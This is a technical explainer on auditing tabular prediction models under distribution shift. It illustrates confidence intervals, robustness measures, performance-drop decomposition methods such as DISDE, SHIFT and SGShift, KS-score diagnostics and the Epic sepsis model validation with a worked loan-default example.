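A decision to accept or refuse an applicant depends on a cut-off and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it should accept applicants whose risk is below 20%. With the perfect model, the lender accepts only the salaried. Out of 1,000 applicants at baseline, 680 of those accepted repay and 120 default, for a profit of $200,000. After the label shift, 510 repay and 240 default, so the lender loses $450,000 even though the AUC is unchanged. Accuracy can't replace this calculation because it counts a refused payer and an accepted defaulter as equally bad. An auditor should count the errors at the lender's real cut-off and weight them by cost.

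The choice of metric can also change which training method looks best. Gardner (2024), in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, describes some models trained for robustness as "metric-brittle". Their accuracy on the worst group was significantly lower when he picked the versions with the lowest average loss on their worst rows than when he picked the most accurate versions. Tree-based models did about equally well either way.

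### The uncertainty of a gap

A gap is the difference between two estimates, and each has its own sampling error. If the baseline accuracy is p₁ on n₁ rows and the scenario accuracy is p₂ on n₂ separate rows, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose the auditor measured A's 90% on 5,000 rows and its 82% on 500. The drop is 8 points with a standard error of 1.8, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way. The scenario rows account for 94% of the variance, so doubling the baseline to 10,000 rows would only narrow the margin to 3.4 points, while doubling the scenario to 1,000 rows would narrow it to 2.5.

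Real benchmarks have the same problem. Gardner and colleagues required a statistically significant gap for every TableShift task, but the 2.6-point gap on the voting task has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the usual 95% interval includes zero.

The formula doesn't apply when the scenario reuses the baseline rows, because the two estimates then share much of their error. For the original loan model, reweighting 1,000 test rows to the 50/50 mix gives a degradation of 4.5 points. Treating the baseline and reweighted error rates as independent would give a margin of 3.8 points. The correct margin is only 1.9 points, because the degradation is 0.3 times the difference between the two groups' error rates. In more complicated cases, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which means drawing rows from the test set at random with replacement, computing both scores from the same draw, and repeating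 this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps gives the interval. This also works for AUC and log loss.

Two models scored on the same rows also need a paired comparison. A's 2-point lead over B on 500 rows is ten applicants. If only A is right about 30 applicants and only B is right about 20, the lead is 2 points plus or minus 2.8, so B might be the better model. If those counts are instead 12 and 2, the margin of error is 1.5 points and A's lead is fairly secure. The 1-point difference between A and the model trained on shifted data is five applicants, too few to show that retraining would help.

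None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. On a *WILDS* task in which models classify tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, repeated runs of the same method averaged 70.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. This variation matters when comparing training methods, but an auditor judging one fixed model can ignore it.

### When the scenario was the worst of many

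The interval of ±3.5 points assumes that the auditor chose the scenario before seeing any results. Suppose instead that the auditor tried ten scenarios, each with 500 separate rows, and reported the one with the largest gap. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the ten. Each scenario gets a 99.5% interval, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and widens the margin to 5.0 points. The probability that all ten intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%, so the interval for the reported scenario is valid too.

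The wider interval is still centred on an exaggerated gap, for the same reason as with PiML's worst cluster. If A's true accuracy were 82% in all ten scenarios, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 2.6 points too low on average, so the auditor would report a gap of about 10.6 points instead of 8. The exaggeration is smaller when one scenario is truly much worse than the rest, because chance then has little influence on which scenario scores lowest.

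Bonferroni's correction is also too strict when the scenarios share most of their rows. The bootstrap can account for this overlap. For each resample, the auditor recomputes every scenario's gap, measures each gap's change from its original value in standard errors, and records the largest change. The auditor then replaces the 1.96 with the 95th percentile of these maxima.

Both corrections require a list of the scenarios that the auditor tried. When the auditor searches thousands of possible subpopulations, that list is too long to manage, so the best remedy is again to choose the scenario on one set of rows and measure the gap on another.

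Developers can make the opposite mistake by keeping the model that happened to do best on the shifted data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways of correcting models that rely on misleading features. The models were selected by their average accuracy across groups on validation data, and those scores significantly overstated accuracy on the test data. In all but one of the datasets, the minority groups had only two examples each. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each example right, it gets both right a quarter of the time, so a developer who tries 20 settings will almost certainly find one that gets both right.

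### Effective robustness

Accurate models often have larger gaps simply because they have more to lose. To allow for this, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, which is a model's performance beyond what its in-distribution score predicts. The tester scores many ordinary models on both populations and fits a line β that predicts scenario accuracy from baseline accuracy. Then

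effective robustness = scenario accuracy − β(baseline accuracy)

Suppose ordinary loan models with a baseline accuracy of 84% average 79% after the campaign, those at 90% average 82%, and a straight line describes the models in between. A is on the line, so its effective robustness is zero and its 8-point drop is normal for such an accurate model. B is one point above the line, with an accuracy of 80% instead of the expected 79%.

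B's better figure is not a reason to prefer it, because A is still more accurate in both populations. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also warns that a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy on the shifted data. The 2020 paper addresses this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in scenario accuracy caused by a robust training method. Suppose the developer made B by applying such a method to an ordinary model that scored 86% at baseline and 80% after the campaign. B's effective robustness is +1, but its relative robustness is zero, because the method lowered baseline accuracy by two points without improving scenario accuracy. TableShift found the same pattern in the robust methods it tested.

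Effective robustness also depends on the baseline the tester chooses. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) re-examined image-and-text models similar to CLIP in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. These models had seemed unusually robust when testers measured every model's baseline on ImageNet, a standard image collection that the CLIP-like models were not trained on. The advantage shrank once Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered the training data of all the models. A bank could make the same mistake with a vendor's credit model trained on other lenders' customers. If those lenders already served many self-employed people, the vendor's model might do well after the campaign because its training data included similar applicants.

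### The accuracy line

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models lie near a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gave the classic evidence from image tasks in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the original and shifted data. On a re-collected version of a popular image test, a line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. On satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

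They drew the lines on a probit scale, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The lines lay away from the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal, so accuracy can drop a lot even when the results closely follow a line.

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) likewise found that ordinary test error was the best in-distribution predictor of error on shifted data. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added no significant information beyond ordinary test error. Accuracy on other shifted datasets was a better predictor than ordinary test error. For a bank, this suggests that a second recorded shift, such as an earlier year or another region, is more informative than a noise test.

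The evidence for tables is weaker. TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81, which means a fitted line explains only about 66% of the variation. A bank with five candidate models can't fit its own line with much confidence.

#### When the line fails or hides a failure

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from an unfamiliar hospital. In such cases, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the new site from the baseline.

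*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied models that fit noisy training labels exactly, in data where a misleading feature also predicted the label. With little noise, models that were more accurate on the original data also did better on the shifted data, but with a lot of noise they did worse. Stopping training before the models memorised the noise restored the usual pattern. Loan records with many wrongly coded defaults might carry a similar risk, although these experiments used images and synthetic data.

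Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks show a line because their shifts do not expose a model's reliance on unstable features. They derive the conditions under which a shift does expose it, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line, so they judge these unsuitable for testing that reliance. The argument is convincing for researchers who want to compare robust training methods. It matters less to an auditor testing a change the lender expects, because if that change does not affect the unstable features, the line fairly describes what will happen.

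An overall line can also hide a group for which the order of the models is reversed. Suppose a fifth of the applicants after the campaign are recent immigrants. A relies heavily on the length of an applicant's domestic credit history, which works well for everyone else. Compared with an ordinary model on the same line, it does better overall but much worse for immigrants:

| Model | Baseline | Scenario, overall | Immigrants (20%) | Other applicants (80%) |
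|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84% | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| Model A | 90% | 82% | 66% | 86% |

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such reversals in image and text benchmarks. The researchers recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly, then searched for large subsets on which the models with higher baseline accuracy did worse. In the most striking case, 1,800 models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays and tested on a fifth. The correlation between baseline and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. The share of X-rays with no disease was almost the same in the full collection and the subset (38% and 39%), so a change in the outcome rate doesn't explain the reversal.

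The result depends on a search designed to find reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues confirmed it with models not used in the search, but on the same selected images, so it is less clear whether a recognisable group of new patients would show the same pattern. One category of lung-lining abnormality was only slightly more common in the selected set (68% against 61%). The subsets also varied widely in size, and in one collection of drawings and photographs the reversal covered only 6% of the shifted images. Still, random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so a selection like PiML's worst-sample would probably have missed the reversal.

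Unstable features can also make estimates of accuracy fail before the outcomes arrive. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's performance on shifted data without labels. The algorithms failed when the subgroups combined an outcome with an attribute strongly but misleadingly linked to it. When the subgroups were the categories of one image collection, the predictions ranked the models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A lender waiting two years for repayment records would therefore get the least help from such estimates when a misleading feature causes the drop in accuracy.

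## Explaining the drop

How a lender can recover from a drop depends on its cause, which the lender cannot tell from the drop's size. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the old repayment records still describe how each kind of applicant behaves, so the developer can refit the model with more weight on the kinds that have become common. If applicants of the same kind now default more often, the old records are out of date however they are weighted, and the lender needs newer outcomes or a feature that accounts for the difference. When both changes occur, the auditor has to work out how much of the drop each one caused.

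### The order of the changes

Suppose the advertising campaign brings the mix of self-employed and salaried applicants to 50/50, and at the same time the model's error among the self-employed rises from 25% to 30% because more of them default unexpectedly. The error among salaried applicants stays at 10%. The overall error then rises by 7 points, from 13% to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

One way to divide the 7 points is to make one change at a time. Changing the mix first raises the error from 13% to 17.5%, and then changing the relationship raises it to 20%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the relationship for 2.5. In the opposite order, changing the relationship raises the error among the self-employed, which brings the total from 13% to 14%. The new mix then raises it to 20%, so the relationship accounts for 1 point and the mix for 6.

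Both calculations are correct. The new mix alone would have caused a drop of 4.5 points, and the new relationship alone a drop of 1 point. The other 1.5 points arise only when both changes occur together, because the self-employed share is 30 points higher and the new relationship adds 5 points of error for those extra applicants (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). Each calculation attributes these 1.5 points to whichever change it applies last.

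Which order to use depends on the question. A manager who wants to know how much lower the error would have been without the campaign needs the figure of 6 points, because the error would then have been 14%. If the question is how much the change in behaviour added to the error, given that the campaign went ahead, the answer is 2.5 points.

### Comparing the two populations on common ground

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by adding a third population. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), compares the old and new relationships only on kinds of people that occur in both populations. If p(x) is the frequency of features x in the old population and q(x) their frequency in the new one, the shared population S has frequencies proportional to

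p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The quantity pq / (p + q) is large only where both p and q are large. It is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for self-employed applicants and 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for salaried applicants. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 makes S 31.7% self-employed.

DISDE then moves from the old population to the new one in three steps. It changes the mix from the old one to S, switches from the old relationship to the new one while the mix stays at S, and finally changes the mix from S to the new one. With μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) for the model's expected loss on people with features x in the old and new populations, the steps are:

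| Term | Definition | Loan model (points) | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P] | 15 × (0.317 − 0.2) = 1.76 | Reweight the old training rows |
| Changed relationship | E_S[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_P] | 5 × 0.317 = 1.59 | Collect new outcomes or add features |
| New or rare cases | E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q] | 20 × (0.5 − 0.317) = 3.66 | Collect rows of the missing kinds |

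The terms add up to the 7 points, apart from rounding. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two mix terms is somewhat arbitrary. In the loan example, both terms come from the same rise in the self-employed share.

#### Estimating the terms

Real tables have too many features for an auditor to tabulate p and q, so DISDE uses a classifier that tries to tell the two samples apart. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows, the procedure is as follows:

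1. Label the old rows 0 and the new rows 1, and train a classifier to predict the label from the features. Its output π(x) is the probability that a row with features x is new.
2. Give each old row the weight π(x) and each new row the weight 1 − π(x).
3. Average the tested model's loss over the weighted old rows, which estimates E_S[μ_P], and over the weighted new rows, which estimates E_S[μ_Q].
4. Subtract, using the ordinary average losses for the old and new populations.

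In the loan data, 500 of the 700 self-employed applicants are new, so π is 0.714 for them. For salaried applicants it is 500/1,300 = 0.385. The weighted old rows contain 200 × 0.714 = 143 self-employed and 800 × 0.385 = 308 salaried applicants, which is the mix in S. The weighted new rows have the same mix. If the samples differ in size and new rows make up a share r of the total, both weights need to be divided by (1 − r)π + r(1 − π).

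The weights favour rows that the classifier can't confidently place in the sample they came from. They also stay bounded, whereas the ordinary weight q/p grows without limit for kinds of people who were rare in the old data. As with PiML's hard-sample method, each row needs a score from a classifier trained on other rows, because a classifier that had memorised the samples would make the two populations appear to have almost nothing in common. Cai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for standard errors.

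#### Where there is no overlap

Suppose the lender introduces a student loan, and students now make up 20% of applicants. The model misclassifies 40% of them. The other applicants have the same mix and error rates as before, so the overall error rises from 13% to 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 13% = 18.4%. All 5.4 extra percentage points fall under new or rare cases. Nobody can tell whether the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed for students, because the old data contain no students.

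If every new applicant were a student, no shared population would exist and the decomposition would be invalid. Software might still return three numbers, because an estimated π is seldom exactly 0 or 1. An auditor should therefore look at the distribution of π first. If nearly all values are close to 0 or 1, the estimate of the changed relationship depends on a few rows.

#### DISDE and Shapley values

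Another way to handle the order is to use Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. For the loan model, the mix then accounts for (4.5 + 6)/2 = 5.25 points of the drop and the relationship for (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75.

| Method | Mix (points) | Relationship (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changed first | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Relationship changed first | 6 | 1 |
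| Shapley average | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| DISDE | 5.4 | 1.6 |

In each row, the relationship's contribution is the 5-point rise in error multiplied by a self-employed share, which is 50%, 20%, 35% and 31.7% in turn. The methods differ only in the population on which they compare the old and new relationships. DISDE also allows a choice of population, through the definition of S. One alternative that Cai and colleagues list uses the smaller of p and q, and attributes 1.4 points to the relationship. Another uses p + q wherever the two are similar enough, and attributes 1.75 points, the same as the Shapley average. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of S.

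Both approaches settle the order by convention. The Shapley average treats the causes symmetrically and extends to more than two, but with five causes it averages over 120 orders. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* points out that Zhang and colleagues, who applied the method to performance changes, also need the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. DISDE needs no graph, and it handles missing overlap, which Cai and colleagues say the Shapley method does not. But DISDE compares only two populations at a time and works only for metrics that average a loss over rows, which excludes the F1 score.

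### Census tests of DISDE

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use 2018 US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They set up the shifts themselves, so they knew which cause the method should find. The three middle columns give the terms in percentage points, and the last gives accuracy on the new population before and after the remedy.

| Shift | Harder familiar cases | Changed relationship | New or rare cases | Remedy | Accuracy |
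|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect all ages | 66% → 73% |
| People up to 25 overrepresented | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight | 69% → 80% |

DISDE found the right broad cause each time. The standard error of the 6.3 points was about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The results are less convincing as a guide to the remedy. In the last row, most of the drop falls under new or rare cases, for which the suggested remedy is to collect more data. Cai and colleagues reweighted instead, because the term for harder familiar cases had grown and the training data did contain people of all ages. Reweighting worked, but a modeller who went by the largest term would have collected more data first.

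The terms also don't show how much of a drop is avoidable. For the perfect loan model, the campaign produces a mix term of 7.5 points, and reweighting could not recover any of it.

### When a variable is missing from the table

People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. Cai and colleagues had removed education from the table, so in the Maryland result a difference in the mix of people appeared as a difference in the relationship between the recorded features and employment. One objection is that if any unrecorded variable can do this, a large relationship term may not show that anyone behaves differently.

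The loan example can show the same effect. In the earlier version with brokers, the model was wrong for 35% of self-employed applicants who used a broker and 15% of those who didn't, and half of the self-employed used one. If the share using one rises to 75%, the error rate among the self-employed rises from 25% to 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 15% = 30%, the same rise that was attributed above to a changed relationship. If the table records whether each applicant used a broker, the error rate for each kind of applicant is unchanged, and all 7 points are attributed to the change in mix, whichever order the calculation uses.

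The objection is correct about what the term means. P(Y|X) relates the outcome to the recorded features, so it can change when something unrecorded changes. The decomposition therefore doesn't support an auditor's claim that self-employed borrowers have become less reliable. But the term is still useful for choosing a remedy. Whether the hidden cause is broker use or a real change in behaviour, reweighting the old rows by the recorded features won't correct for it, but a new feature or newer outcomes might.

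The auditor can also test a suspected variable. DISDE accepts any set of variables in place of X, including ones the model never uses. If the lender can identify from its payment records which applicants came through brokers, the auditor can add broker use to the decomposition without changing the model. A relationship term that falls to zero would support the suspicion. However, each added variable reduces the overlap between the two samples by making them easier to tell apart. With enough added variables, almost no applicants in the old population resemble any in the new one.

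An experiment on satellite images shows how strongly the attribution depends on these variables. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with DANN, a method that learns features whose distribution is similar in the old and new images. For the ordinary network, changes in the distribution of its learned features accounted for the whole 7.4-point drop. DANN reduced that part to 1.7 points, but a changed relationship between its features and the outcome added another 5.3, so DANN did no better overall.

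### Which cause dominates in tables

Most methods for handling shift assume that only the inputs change. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this focus to image and language tasks, where input shifts dominate. A photograph usually contains everything needed to name the object in it, wherever it was taken, but a table row leaves out many factors that affect the outcome. Two people with identical rows can therefore have different chances of the same outcome in different places.

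WhyShift, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, uses this distinction to study tabular shifts. To locate a changed relationship, it fits one model to each population, then fits a decision tree to the difference between their predictions. The tree describes the kinds of people for whom the two models' predictions differ most. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues for the finding that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

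*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* took six settings from WhyShift and used DISDE to separate the two causes. The relationship dominated in three of them: predicting income in Puerto Rico with a model from California, whether people move house in Hawaii with a model from Mississippi, and public health insurance in Louisiana with a model from Nebraska. The mix dominated in the other three: public health insurance in New York between 2010 and 2017, and two income tasks built around different shares of younger people.

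The even split doesn't show how common each cause is, because the researchers chose settings to cover both. All three relationship shifts are moves to another place, where wages, prices and insurance rules differ but aren't included in the data. The one recorded change over time was mainly a change in the mix, although other research describes concept shift as the main way tabular data changes over time. Data from one state over seven years isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

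The evaluation also cannot show that concept shift is harder on models in general. XGBoost and TabPFN v2 were both more accurate in the settings where a change in the mix of cases accounted for most of the drop, but those settings involve different prediction tasks, which may be easier. The 2024 study of language-model embeddings covers far more moves, 7,650 between pairs of places, but they all come from three census datasets. On this evidence, an auditor has good reason to suspect a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes when a model moves to a new state or country, but has to check whether the same is true for a bank's loans from one year to the next.

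### Finding the applicants and features responsible

An average can hide a large change in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* gives the example of a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The 2-point difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy may have fallen much more for some group of patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, looks for such groups in two stages. The auditor first sets the smallest group worth considering, as a share of both populations, and the largest tolerable drop in performance.

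In the first stage, SHIFT runs separate tests for whether a changed mix or a changed relationship has made any group of that size lose more than the limit. It changes the mix first. In that order, the changed relationship accounts for a loss of 2.5 points for the loan model overall, but 5 points among the self-employed. If the limit were 4 points, an auditor who looked only at the average would find the relationship's effect acceptable, while SHIFT would flag it, given enough data.

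In the second stage, SHIFT looks for the features responsible. For a changed relationship, it builds candidate explanations in which the new default risk depends only on an applicant's old risk and one or a few features, such as employment type. It then tests each candidate and reports it as a possible explanation if the test finds no group in which the unexplained loss exceeds the limit.

In SHIFT's second stage, a significant result counts against a candidate explanation. A small sample makes SHIFT miss real problems in the first stage and keep explanations in the second that a larger sample would have ruled out, so a long list of candidate features may only mean that there were few data. The tests don't assume a causal graph or that any candidate is true, but they need outcomes from both populations, and the groups must occur in both. SHIFT found the right causes in simulations, and in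 experiments on real data it led to targeted corrections that improved performance.

#### A small correction to the old model

SGShift, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, deals only with changed relationships. Fitting a separate model to each population, as WhyShift does, adds the errors of both models together, and the new population often has too few outcomes for a good model. SGShift keeps the old model and learns a correction from the new rows:

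new log-odds of default = old log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

The method fits the coefficients δ to the new outcomes, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values that sets most of them to exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are the explanation. Suppose the old model predicts a 40% default rate for self-employed applicants and 45% of them now default, while salaried applicants still default at the predicted 15%. The correction is about +0.2 in log-odds for self-employment and zero for everything else.

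This can mistake the old model's existing errors for a shift. A model that predicts 20% for everyone needs a correction of +0.98 for the self-employed even if they default at 40% in both the old and new populations, so SGShift would wrongly report a shift. A second version therefore fits two corrections at once, one for both populations and one for the new population only. It penalises the shared correction less, so the shared correction absorbs errors that the model makes in both populations.

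A third version guards against selecting features by chance. It adds a synthetic "knockoff" of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the outcome. A real feature counts only if it does clearly better than its knockoff. Under the assumptions of the knockoff method, this limits the expected share of false discoveries.

When Lyu and colleagues introduced changes into real datasets, SGShift identified the altered features much more accurately than the comparison methods. On hospital data, it found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived, which agrees with medical findings. On genetic data, it found rare variants whose link with lupus differed by ancestry.

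SGShift's main assumption is that a few recorded features can describe the change. If that holds, the number of new rows needed grows mainly with the number of features that changed, and only slowly with the total number of features in the table. A broad change, such as a recession that affects nearly every kind of borrower differently, would violate this assumption. A missing variable can also lead the method to select the wrong feature. If brokers bring in riskier applicants who mostly ask for large loans, and the table records loan size but not brokers, SGShift may select loan size.

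### A fall in the KS score

Banks often monitor the KS score instead of the error rate, and a large fall in it starts a formal investigation. DISDE can't divide that fall directly, because the KS score is a gap between two cumulative distributions and not an average over rows. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, gives a procedure that reweights the old rows and recomputes the score. It has four steps, and the bank stops as soon as the remaining fall is within its limit:

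1. Bootstrap the percentage change in the KS score. Continue only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the limit, which Wang sets at a fall of 20%.
2. Set aside products or sales channels that exist in only one period, and reweight the old rows to the new mix of the others.
3. Train a classifier to tell the periods apart, and reweight the old rows again so that their features match the new ones.
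4. Treat any excessive fall that remains as deterioration of the model, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data. When two products swapped shares, from 70/30 to 30/70, the KS score fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Reweighting by product reduced the fall to 1.5%, so the procedure stopped at the second step. In another simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and the score fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data to match the new features lowered its score to 20.7%, so the new mix explained the fall. When Wang instead weakened the model's ability to separate defaulters from payers, the score fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting left the old score at 75.4%, so a change in mix did not explain that fall.

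Wang states that the features in the last simulation had the same distribution in both periods, yet the classifier's AUC was 0.644, which Wang calls close to uninformative. If the distributions were the same, the AUC should be near 0.5 on rows the classifier wasn't trained on. A likely reason for the higher value is that the classifier was scored on rows it had memorised. This did little harm here, but it could distort the weights on real data.

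The stopping rule can hide a real problem. Suppose the old KS score is 50%, the new mix alone would bring it to 40%, and a changed relationship brings it down to 33%. The total fall of 34% starts an investigation. Once the bank adjusts for the mix, the remaining fall from 40% to 33% is 17.5%, which is within the limit. The bank would then close the case without investigating the changed relationship.

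The procedure also begins only if the score falls. For the perfect loan model, the advertising campaign raises the KS score from 25% to 31% and also raises the AUC, even though the error rate gets worse. The final step assumes that whatever the recorded features can't explain is the model's fault, but the broker example contradicts this.

### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

So far, we have assumed that the outcome means the same thing in both periods. But a recorded default is only a proxy for whether someone was a bad risk, and the proxy can change. If a lender starts recording a default after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, more applicants with the same features are recorded as defaulting, although nobody pays any differently. A decomposition would count this as a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome.

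Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, designed five checks for models trained on such outcomes. They fixed the thresholds and the rules for interpreting them before looking at the results, so that they couldn't choose a convenient explanation. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016, when the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%.

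| Check | Result | Threshold | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC from the 2013 baseline | None (it rose by 0.007 to 0.017) | 0.02 | Stable |
| Lead in AUC of a model trained on 2016 loans | 0.008 to 0.016 | 0.02 | Small |
| Calibration error | 7.1 to 8.1 points | 5 points | Poor |
| Change in each feature's link with default, relative to chance | 2.5 times | 2 times | Borderline |
| Response to artificially changed outcomes | Clear only for the largest change and one kind of model | Set relative to the real gap | May miss subtle changes |

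The models still ranked borrowers as well as before, but the risks they predicted were too low. Adding one constant to every borrower's log-odds, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, reduced the calibration error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. This suggests a change in the outcome rate more than a new relationship between particular features and default. The distinction matters because DISDE, applied to the features, would attribute much of a label shift to a changed relationship. In the earlier label-shift example, the loan model's error rose by 8 points. Changing the mix before the relationship attributes 0.75 points to the mix and 7.25 to the relationship. Cai and colleagues allow the outcome to be used in place of X, which attributes all 8 points to the change in the outcome rate.

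The evidence against a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome is modest. In the last check, Shoeibi and colleagues altered up to 9.2% of the 2016 outcomes according to a fixed rule, but only the random forests responded clearly. The models had an AUC of around 0.65, so the relationship they had captured was already weak, and a small change in it would be hard to see.

They also could not establish why the default rate rose. The public dataset leaves out loans that were still running when data collection ended, and doesn't give that date. A loan can default early, while a good borrower may take years to finish paying. Suppose 16 of every 100 loans from 2016 eventually default, and all 16 have defaulted by the time collection ends, but only 53 of the 84 good borrowers have finished paying. The data would contain 69 loans with a default rate of 23%, although the true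 rate was still 16%. If that is what happened, the model's predictions were right, and a lender that recalibrated them to 23% would overcharge its borrowers.

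## What an auditor can conclude from a drop

After the advertising campaign, the loan model's error rises from 13% to 17.5%. If the lender can tolerate an error of 16%, an auditor might advise against using the model for the new applicants. That advice rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The scenario resembles conditions that the model may meet.
2. The auditor has measured the model's performance on the scenario well.
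3. Performance on the scenario predicts performance in use.
4. The drop is larger than the use can tolerate.
5. So the lender should restrict, repair or refuse the model.

In the loan example, the campaign gives the auditor reason to expect more self-employed applicants, but how strong that reason is can vary. If the lender hasn't yet signed a contract with the accounting-software firm, the auditor can advise using the model now and reconsidering if the self-employed share of applicants passes 40%, where the error reaches 16%.

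### A drop without a shift

Sampling error can undermine the second premise, and so can searching many scenarios for the worst one. The premise can also fail when the baseline and scenario scores measure different things, as they did for a widely used hospital model.

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies software for medical records, offers hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers took the risk scores that the model had produced during ordinary care and calculated its AUC in three ways:

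| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row. The researchers suspect that the model relies on orders for tests and antibiotics. A warning that arrives after those orders is of little use, because the doctors who placed them already suspect the problem.

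If a model scores 0.87 in its developer's evaluation and 0.62 at a new hospital, some or all of the drop may come from differences in how the two evaluations were done. Before attributing the drop to the new patients, an auditor should score both populations using the same outcome definition, time cut-off and exclusions.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The best-known test of Epic's model has this problem. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on data from outside its development. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity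 of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert threshold that Wong, Otles and colleagues examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

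The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't measure degradation alone, because the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and removed scores from patients the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of onset and timing.

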